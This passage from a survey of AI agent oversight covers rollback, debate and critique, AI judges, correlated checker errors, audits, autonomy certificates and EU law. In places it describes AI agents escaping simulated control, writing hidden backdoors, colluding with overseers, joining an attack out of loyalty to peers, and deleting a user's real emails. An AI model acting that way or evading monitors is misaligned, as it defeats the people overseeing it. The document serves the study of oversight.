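Rollback can also help an agent finish its work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets agents return to an earlier point in a task, restoring both the files and the conversation and adding a note on what had gone wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. When the system restored the conversation but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, worse than with no rollback, apparently because the agent struggled to fix changes it no longer remembered making.

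In these tasks, the agent received a message saying which requirement it had failed, which made it easier to decide when to go back. Harmful side effects usually produce no such message.

Frequent snapshots used to be slow because they copied the sandbox's whole memory. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) save only what has changed since the previous snapshot, including the state of running programs. They compared their system with two existing sandboxes on programming tasks. The last column multiplies the time for one snapshot by 1,000.

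| System | Save a snapshot | Restore one | Saving at each of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | 11 seconds |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms | 14 minutes |
| E2B | 1,072.0 ms | 424.7 ms | 18 minutes |

DeltaBox also does this work while the agent waits for the model's next response, so the agent loses no time. At this speed, a developer could take a snapshot before every action. The fastest restores need a copy of the program in memory; without one, restoring takes 9.29 ms.

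### What rollback cannot undo

Snapshots cover only the system that takes them. AgentRewind restores files in the project folder, but it cannot take back a network request or a change at an outside service. Restoring a snapshot can even lead the agent to repeat such an action. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that makes a bank payment and is then restored to an earlier point. The agent no longer has a record of the payment, so it creates a new reference number and pays again, and the bank accepts it as a separate transaction. A record of outside actions that survives the rollback would let the software block the second payment.

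A second action can make up for some outside actions, as a refund does for a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes systems that prepare these compensating actions in advance and run them in reverse order if a task fails. This does not always restore the original state, since a customer who gets a refund may have missed a bill in the meantime.

Rollback can also destroy other people's work. In a test by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a file to its state before an agent's edit also removed a later edit by someone else. Merging the versions preserved the later edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added since, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started. The longer people wait to undo an agent's work, the more later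 work rollback can destroy.

Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks for which Zhong and colleagues knew whether recovery was possible, 40% involved data that nobody could fully recover. The true share is probably lower, since people have less reason to report losses they can easily repair.

Disclosed information is the clearest case of a change that can't be undone. According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration is possible only if there is a full record of the earlier state and authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup provides only the record. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, deleting the sent message does not remove the stranger's copy. YoloFS can therefore block access to a sensitive file until the user decides whether the agent may read it, rather than relying on undo to protect secrets.

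## Using AI to judge work that people cannot check

People can undo an agent's mistake only if they recognise it as one. Lack of time, attention or information often prevents this, but an overseer with plenty of all three may still misjudge some kinds of work.

Suppose an agent spends four days analysing patient records and concludes that a treatment works. Sun and colleagues point out that changing an evaluation criterion can alter a research conclusion, and that dropping incomplete records can change which population the data represent. A reviewer can find out that the agent dropped 300 records, but experts may disagree about whether it should have, and no automatic test can settle the question.

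Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Such a task has no clear criteria for success, and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Both conditions are necessary, because people reliably recognise a bus in a photo without being able to define one. As an example of flawed judgement, the researchers cite the aether, which 19th-century physicists believed carried light waves. Experiments eventually corrected the physicists, but such correction is safe only if a mistake does little harm before someone finds it.

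Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents' errors to be harder to spot than human ones, because training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, such as naming a test file in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. The researchers argue for this rather than testing it, and their argument concerns AI safety research. Much ordinary software is easier to judge because people can run it and see whether it works.

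### Four proposals

Researchers have proposed several ways for AI to help an overseer who is less capable than the system being judged.

| Proposal | How it works | What it needs | Difficulty with long trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | A second model looks for flaws, and the judge reads its objections | A critic that finds flaws the judge would miss | The critic needs the files and logs as well as the result |
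| Debate | Two models argue for opposing answers before a judge | A judge who can check the arguments, and debaters who don't collude | A run can go wrong in many ways, so there may be no single claim to argue about |
| Decomposition | People or models judge easier parts, then combine the verdicts | Parts that someone can judge, and a sound way to combine them | Several harmless-looking steps can do harm together |
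| Chain of overseers | A trusted model checks a stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one | Success at every link | A model that wrongly passed one check carries out the next |

Much of this research aims to produce better training signals. A wrong verdict in training can teach a model a bad habit, but it does no immediate damage. The same methods can also help a user decide whether to accept finished work. If a critic finds an error in an answer, the user can discard the answer. But by the time a critic finds an error in an agent's trajectory, the agent may already have sent emails or deleted data.

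To prevent such harm, a check has to finish before the action runs, and holding a debate before each of 1,000 steps would be slow and expensive. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) is one of the few proposals for this setting. Its method works while an agent carries out a sequence of actions and requires neither a debate nor retraining the model.

### Critique and debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. If one model defends a false answer, its opponent can show the judge where the flaw is. In early experiments, judges answered questions about a text they could not see, while the debaters quoted from it. Judges were more accurate with debate than with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer. The advantage shrank when judges could read the text, so part of it came from the debaters supplying evidence.

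Consultancy resembles an agent presenting its finished work to a user. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors in consultancies with human judges arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. However, the consultants had to argue for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. This may have made consultancy look worse than it would with a model that argues for its own answer.

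*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed this handicap. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its own solution. In the debate version, a critic running on the same model decided whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The tests used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles with known answers.

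The gain in the table is the difference in score between debate and consultancy, where the score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Task | Strong model and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
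| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. The critic in these pairs was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from the effect of general capability.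 The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

Rebuttals added almost nothing, since judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. A single independent critique therefore provides most of the benefit with less computation.

Nobody knows yet how well this applies to agents. The test problems had short solutions and known answers, while an agent's task may have neither. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and any ranking of oversight methods for agents in production as premature.

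### AI review of agents' code

AI critique is already widely used for code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of OpenAI's Codex trained to review proposed changes. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. It can read the whole repository and run code, whereas earlier reviewers were typically given only the changed lines. This helped it find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

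OpenAI accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs so that developers would keep using it. A comment is worth making if this value is positive:

*P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm*

For example, suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 5. The reviewer should then comment if it assigns the comment at least a 23% chance of being correct. It should not comment on a typing error that takes no one any time, however high that chance is. Checks used in training can be more sensitive, because their false alarms don't interrupt anyone.

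The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. This matters because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and could learn to get around its own checks. But the figures cover only problems the reviewer raised, so they leave out any bug that the model misses both as author and as reviewer.

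In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found fewer bugs in Codex's code than in human code. Its performance also dropped faster on Codex's code than on human code as the researchers cut its computation.

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) measured what AI judges miss. Three models judged patches from 35 coding agents for 250 real software problems, and Li compared the models' verdicts with the projects' test results. The table gives the median across the agents.

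| Judge | Accepted failed patches | Rejected successful patches |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% | 22% |

If an agent fails 20% of its tasks, a patch approved by Gemini 3.5 Flash still has about a 15% chance of being faulty, and one approved by GPT-6 Sol has about an 11% chance.

Failures by stronger agents were also more convincing. On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed patches from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Li found the same pattern with eight configurations of another coding agent. An overseer that works well today may therefore catch a smaller share of failures after the agent improves, even if the overseer hasn't changed.

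These judges were given only the problem description and the patch, so a reviewer that can run the code should do better. The projects' tests are also imperfect, so some patches that failed them may have been sound.

Judges did better on whole trajectories in a second part of the study, which used 1,106 expert-labelled runs by web agents. Depending on the agent, one GPT-4o judge accepted between 5% and 18% of failed runs. But judging trajectories also introduces new errors. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists a preference for longer trajectories, whether or not the extra steps are useful, and a failure to notice calls to tools that don't exist.

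### Splitting a judgement into parts

A person who cannot judge four days of an agent's work may still be able to judge whether the agent loaded the right file or whether one calculation is correct. In iterated amplification, a model learns from answers that people and AI assistants put together by solving easier subquestions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a similar method, recursive reward modelling, in which models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, which then help train more capable ones. Process reward models score the individual steps of a solution. The evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics and code, where single steps often have clear answers.

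Bowkis and colleagues argue that after work is split into parts, some parts will still require difficult judgements, such as how relevant an experiment is to the overall conclusion. They say splitting helps only if people judge these parts more reliably than the whole.

The other obstacle is combining the verdicts. Suppose ten checks each have a 50% chance of passing an unsafe system. If the checks are independent, the system passes all ten about once in 1,000 times. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would pass anything, the system passes about 10% of the time. That is about 100 times as often, even if each check is sound given its assumptions. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods don't handle such correlations satisfactorily.

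A similar problem affects scores for individual steps. In their survey of long tasks, Chen and colleagues warn that the signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may be based on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent could then learn to score well on both without doing the task better.

Long trajectories can also contain steps that are harmless alone but harmful together. For example, one step may export a customer list to a folder, and another may make that folder public. A reviewer who sees only one of these steps has no reason to object.

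### Teams of agents that check one another

Splitting the work among agents can have the same effect as splitting the judgement. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety conflicted with cost or popularity. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

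Each team had a manager, who divided the work, and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. Teams built less safe programs than single agents, but the gap varied greatly by model and task. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents'. The difference was 35 or 36 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a model alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of the same model will behave.

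The main cause in the sepsis task appears to be diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though that figure depends on the labels of another Claude model, which identified the behaviours in the transcripts. In the news task, they explained the gap consistently for only one of the models.

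In tests by Srinivasan and colleagues, having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap. They tried assigned reviewers, mutual review and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to focus on safety. They also tried a group chat, which did not reliably close the gap either.

Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. The most reliable design also had the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing the work. In the sepsis task, this design made teams about as safe as single agents. A similar combination worked best when teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical requests.

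The study covers only Claude models, and single agents are a convenient standard rather than a proven ideal. But it suggests that adding reviewers is not enough if each checks only one part, and that someone also has to test the whole and have the authority to change it.

### Chains of overseers

If people can oversee only weak models, they might have a trusted weak model oversee a somewhat stronger one, and continue upwards from there. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would hold. They had models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or contain a "Houdini". From the results, they gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and it predicts the Guard's chance of winning as:

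*P = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(H − G)/400</sup>)*

*G* and *H* are the players' ratings in that game. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point disadvantage gives about 9%. The researchers then fitted curves relating these ratings to the models' general capability, which they measured with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

The table shows the estimated success rate with the best number of links when the overseen system is 400 points above the first trusted overseer in general capability.

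| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge could be right 50% of the time by flipping a coin. The estimates generally fall further as the gap grows.

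A longer chain makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If ten steps each succeed independently 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 35% of the time. The best number of steps depends on the game. If the overseer improves faster with general capability than its opponent does, longer chains help with larger capability gaps. If the opponent already has the advantage at equal capability, a single step is usually best.

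Engels and colleagues calculated the results for these chains from single games, without running a chain. The calculation treats the links as independent, and the Houdinis were models from 2025 or earlier that misbehaved because they were instructed to. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for today's agents. How quickly overseers and opponents improve as models become more capable is more informative. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but not noticeably better Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis gained more than the Guards, but mainly because stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those written by weaker models.

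Bowkis and colleagues describe a process that AI companies might adopt, in which each generation of agents helps produce the evidence that the next is safe. If one assessment wrongly finds an agent safe, that unsafe agent helps write the next assessment.

### Who checks the overseer?

A second AI overseer can check the first, but only if it makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim as:

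*p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If each checker accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% do.

The researchers tested 15 openly available models on five sets of true and false claims. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 when the researchers read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. In the example above, that reduces the shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving one checker's error rate instead would reduce them to 2.9%. A more accurate second checker can reduce shared errors more than one from a different family.

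Larger panels don't solve the problem either. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, they carry about as much information as this many independent judges:

*k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)*

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, and the panel was either barely better than its best member or worse. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but it outperformed every individual judge. A panel can therefore still be useful, but agreement among 21 judges is much weaker evidence than 21 independent confirmations would be.

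More capable models may make this worse. Two papers from 2025, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models' errors become more similar as the models improve.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no answer key. Each model judges two opposite claims separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. An organisation could ask an overseer whether an agent stayed within its permissions and, separately, whether it exceeded them. This exposes contradictions but not consistent mistakes, which are more common among checkers trained to answer such pairs consistently.

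Shared errors can occur without intent, but in collusion the overseer and the system it oversees cooperate to deceive people. Engels and colleagues assumed that debaters would really oppose each other, but acknowledge that advanced agents might not. None of these experiments tested collusion. Some agents did join the attack on Hugging Face partly to help their peers, which shows that agents can cooperate against their instructions. Preventing an overseer from communicating with the agent would make collusion harder, but two copies of the same model might behave alike without exchanging a message.

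### Human audits of a random sample

To find out how often AI overseers fail, people have to check some of the work themselves. If they choose trajectories at random, including those the AI approved, they can estimate how many failures get through. Suppose a share *p* of approved trajectories contains a serious failure and auditors recognise a share *r* of the failures they look at. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they need to audit:

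*n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pr)*

The last column assumes that auditors recognise 40% of failures, close to the share of silent defects that participants fixed in *Looks Fine to Me*.

| Failure rate | Audits needed if auditors recognise every failure | Audits needed if they recognise 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 74 |
| 5% | 59 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,488 |

If each audit takes 8 hours, 299 audits would take one person 299 working days. Audits are therefore practical for finding common failures but not rare ones. They also happen after the work is done, so they improve later oversight but do not prevent the failures in the sample.

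AI judges can reduce human work, but perhaps not by much. In Li's study, combining 80 audited tasks with AI verdicts on the rest made a comparison of two versions of a coding agent only 5% more precise than the audits alone. Old audits are a poor substitute for new ones. When Li corrected the judges' scores for a new version using error rates from the previous version, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

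The calculation also depends on *r*, which is hard to measure for work that people cannot judge. If auditors never recognise a certain kind of failure, no sample is large enough to reveal it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest estimating how well reviewers do on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, or having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another looks for them with AI assistance. These tests measure how often reviewers find errors already known to somebody, and the rate could be lower for errors that nobody has thought to plant.

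## Outside limits on autonomy: certificates, laws and the case against full autonomy

If audits show that overseers miss too many of an agent's failures, someone has to give the agent less autonomy. Currently, developers decide which levels of autonomy a product offers, and users or their employers choose among them. Several proposals would place outside limits on these choices.

### The case against full autonomy

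*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues against building any fully autonomous agent, which it defines as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance.

The scale has five levels, based on how much of the program the model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no influence on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between two paths. At the third, it picks a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, the model writes new functions, whereas at the lower levels people decide which functions exist.

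This last step matters most for security. As long as developers control the code an agent can run, they can rule out some kinds of harm in advance, for example by blocking communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create security holes nobody foresaw, or build a process that gets around a safeguard.

Mitchell and colleagues examined how an agent's benefits and risks for 14 values change with its autonomy. For efficiency, more autonomy can increase both the benefits and the risks, but for safety, security and privacy they found that the risks grow. They found no clear benefit of full autonomy, and think agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

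They also cite a false alarm from 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered the error. This is a good argument for leaving irreversible decisions to people with independent evidence. It is a weaker argument for limiting systems' ability to write code, since a system that launched missiles by fixed rules would have been extremely dangerous even if it couldn't write code.

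The definition would also be hard to apply. Claude Code constantly writes and runs new code, so whether it is fully autonomous depends on whether a sandbox or a permission prompt counts as a limit. A ban on agents that write their own code would not cover an agent that sends standard emails whenever a database entry changes, even though that agent may run with nobody involved.

Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could help researchers understand human intelligence and compensate for human errors. Some also expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous, and hope it will help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system. Their reply doesn't address tasks where human involvement makes the result worse, one of the few cases where Feng and colleagues consider level 5 justified.

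The review relied on research, product descriptions and news reports, and did not measure how often agents cause harm. Usage data from Anthropic suggest that autonomy alone is a poor guide to which tasks are dangerous. Claude rated groups of similar tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy but 1.7 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in laboratories scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Capping autonomy at 5 would restrict the reminders but not the chemical handling. More autonomy could still make either task riskier, and some of the recorded actions may have been simulated.

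### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

The Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents recommends that humans make decisions at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Developers can relax these requirements once an agent has proved reliable.

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. At first, an employee approves every payment. After several months without a serious mistake, the employee approves only payments above $1,000 and those to new suppliers. With this approach, nobody has to agree in advance how much autonomy agents should have, and a failure is a reason to restore the earlier checks.

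But a good record can be less reassuring than it looks. As with random audits, showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 payments without a serious mistake, and someone has to check those payments well enough to notice a serious mistake.

The record also applies only to similar conditions. Summer Yue's agent had worked well on a small test inbox before it deleted emails from the real one.

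An agent might even behave well only until it has more autonomy. The companion report covers agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but leaves out agents that work as engineered while pursuing the wrong goals. It also lists self-improving agents as an open problem. The record of such an agent partly describes an earlier version. A good record is therefore a reasonable basis for relaxing checks on frequent, reversible actions, but a much weaker one for rare, irreversible actions.

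### The dispute over mandatory approval

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was too early for rules to prescribe how people interact with agents. It advised against requiring human approval of every action and said regulators should focus instead on whether people can monitor agents effectively and intervene.

The best argument for this view is that approval works poorly in practice. The testers in Anthropic's later experiment stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Anthropic also argues that an agent's autonomy depends on the model, the user and the product together, so tests before release cannot fully capture it. A rule written for one way of working could soon be out of date. However, Anthropic sells agents and benefits from flexible rules, and its data do not show that people who monitor an agent catch harmful actions in time.

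Neither Mitchell and colleagues nor the Singapore Consensus calls for human approval of every action, but rules could still require it for some, as Singapore's IMDA recommends. In its framework for agents, IMDA advises organisations to define checkpoints that need human approval and lists four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user.

An approval rule is relatively easy to enforce, because an inspector can check whether an agent waits for approval before a bank transfer. It is harder to check whether someone is in a position to intervene. But a company could comply with an approval rule while its employees approve every prompt without reading it. An inspector could test both approval and the ability to intervene by planting harmful actions in ordinary work and counting how many of those actions people stop in time.

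| Position | Who sets the limit | What it opposes | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Developers, who should never go beyond partial autonomy | Agents that write and run code beyond set limits, however good their record | Fully autonomous agents provide large benefits that supervised ones cannot, without more serious harm |
| Singapore Consensus | Developers and the organisations using the agent, based on its performance | Autonomy granted by default | Agents with good records often fail when their tools or tasks change |
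| Anthropic | Developers and users, under rules about whether people can intervene | Rules that require approval of every action | People who monitor agents miss harmful actions that approvers catch |

Researchers could settle part of this with an experiment that randomly assigns people to approve every action, approve only irreversible ones, or watch the agent and interrupt it if needed. They would then count how many planted harmful actions each group stopped before they took effect. Yan's study compared several forms of approval, but none of its groups watched a running agent.

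Even a large experiment would not settle the argument about full autonomy, because the argument is about rare disasters that a few hundred sessions are unlikely to reveal. Anyone who thinks such a disaster could happen and would be irreversible has a reason to support a ban without waiting for empirical evidence.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. An autonomy certificate would apply to an agent with a particular model, prompts and tools in a particular environment. To get one:

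1. The developer gives the outside body a working copy of the agent, deployed privately for testing.
2. The developer also submits an autonomy case, a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher.
3. The outside body runs its own private tests to check these claims.
4. If the agent passes, the outside body issues a certificate for that level. If not, it asks for a new version of the agent or the case.

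The outside body could be a government agency such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. The autonomy case is modelled on the safety case, an argument that a system is safe in a given setting. A developer could use one to support the other, for example by arguing that an agent is safe for high-stakes work partly because it has a level 3 certificate and will consult its user before acting.

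The certificate would be part of the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it. This could help them decide which agents to combine. A team made up only of level 1 agents would wait for instructions that never come, and a team of level 5 agents would be hard to steer or correct. A website could also use certificates to refuse agents above a certain level.

A developer has to renew the certificate when the agent's specifications or environment change. An agent that gains a tool for modifying a database, for instance, should seek approval in more situations. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor changes, which would need a clear definition of "minor". Anthropic writes that Claude Code improves daily, so under a strict reading of the renewal rule its certificate would never last long.

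A certificate also does not measure danger directly. Feng and colleagues criticise company safety policies that treat an agent's ability to earn money on its own as a warning sign. A level 4 agent that can do the same after one click from its user is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs no click.

### An assisted evaluation, step by step

Feng and colleagues suggest finding out which level to certify by giving the agent more help each round until it passes. In this "assisted evaluation", the helper can be a person or another AI agent.

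Suppose an evaluator tests the invoice agent on 100 tasks and requires a success rate of 90%. The results are illustrative.

| Round | Help from the user | Tasks completed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (level 5) | 62 | Fail |
| 2 | Login details, approvals and rejections (level 4) | 81 | Fail |
| 3 | Also answers questions and gives feedback (level 3) | 93 | Pass |

The agent is therefore rated level 3. An evaluator who expected this could save time by starting with round 3 and then checking whether the agent still passed with less help.

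The rating depends on the required success rate. If the evaluator asked for only 80%, the same agent would be rated level 4, and at 60% it would be rated level 5. The rating also depends on chance, since an agent that completes 93 of 100 tasks could have a true success rate from about 86% to 97%.

A more serious problem is that the evaluation measures how much help the agent needs, while the certificate is supposed to limit what the agent does without help. In round 1, the agent worked alone and failed 38 tasks. If some of these failures were payments to the wrong supplier, the agent's need for level 3 help did not prevent them. The outside body would also have to test whether the agent, or the software around it, stops and waits for the user. This test is hard for agents that rarely ask for missing information.

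*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a different paper from Anthropic's similarly named study, proposes scoring the code that runs an agent without running the agent, which is cheaper and avoids the risk of harm during testing. Feng and colleagues object that code does not capture how the user and the agent interact. But the code may be the best place to find out whether an agent can skip an approval step, so an evaluator has good reason to use both methods.

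### A product that changes level with one setting

Certificates are simplest for agents that always work at one level of autonomy. Claude Code does not, because its user can switch between Manual mode, auto mode and running without permission checks.

An outside body could certify the whole product at the highest level of autonomy that any of its settings allows. This would be accurate but not very informative, because the same certificate would cover a developer who approves every command and one who leaves the agent running unattended overnight.

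It could instead certify each mode separately. The product would then have to display the certificate for whichever mode the user had selected. Other people would know more about how the agent is running, but users could still choose any mode. To enforce a maximum of level 3, the developer or the employer would have to lock the higher settings.

Locking modes may still leave gaps, because many users have rules that let some commands run without approval. Two users in Manual mode can therefore give the agent very different amounts of freedom. A certificate would have to limit these rules as well. This supports Anthropic's point that autonomy depends partly on the user, but a cap still works if the software enforces it regardless of what the user prefers.

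### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of some agents. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

The Act classifies a system as "high-risk" mainly by what it is for, not by how autonomous it is. The uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include sorting job applications, scoring exams, assessing credit and controlling safety components of infrastructure or surgical robots. An agent that repairs a company's website is generally not covered, but the same agent probably would be if the company used it to select job applicants. Neither Summer Yue's inbox nor OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation appears to fit any of the listed uses, so Article 14 would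 probably not have applied to either.

For most of these uses, Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring
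- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules

If the length of the tasks AI models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold between December 2026 and the first of these dates.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume it meets the corresponding requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, so developers still have no official standard for what effective human oversight of an agent involves.

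Companies that use a high-risk system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. For certain systems that identify people biometrically, the Act requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is a form of mandatory approval, but it applies to one kind of decision and not to every step the system takes.

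Singapore's framework for agents is guidance, so its four approval triggers do not bind companies the way the AI Act does. In a case study on OpenClaw, IMDA recommends putting the off switch in a separate part of the system that the agent cannot tamper with. China's AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" of highly autonomous operations, and a May 2026 guide from the country's internet regulator calls for a central register of agents. The Singapore Consensus cites no legislation on stopping an agent other than the AI Act, and describes the governance of agents as only beginning to emerge.

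### Could an observer with an off switch meet these requirements?

Article 14 lists what a system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table compares this list, as reproduced by the law firms Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal, with what a level 5 observer can do.

| Overseers must be able to | Could an observer do this? |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and detect problems | Yes, if the logs are clear and arrive in time |
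| Remain aware of automation bias | Yes |
| Interpret the output correctly | Yes, with enough knowledge and suitable tools |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Only if the output has no effect until a person acts on it |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Yes, if the off switch leaves everything in a safe state |

Suppose an agent ranks job applicants and gives the list to a manager. The manager cannot steer the agent but can ignore its list, so an observer could plausibly meet all five requirements. If the agent also sends rejections itself, a manager who notices an unfair one in the log can switch the agent off but cannot override that single decision within the product. The manager could write to the applicant and reverse the rejection if the job is still open.

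The second agent would probably not meet Article 14, though regulators may interpret "appropriate and proportionate" differently. Its developer could fix this by holding each rejection until a manager has had a chance to change it.

The off switch may also need work, because ending an agent's process can leave a task half done. The developer would have to define a safe state and test whether the agent reaches it.

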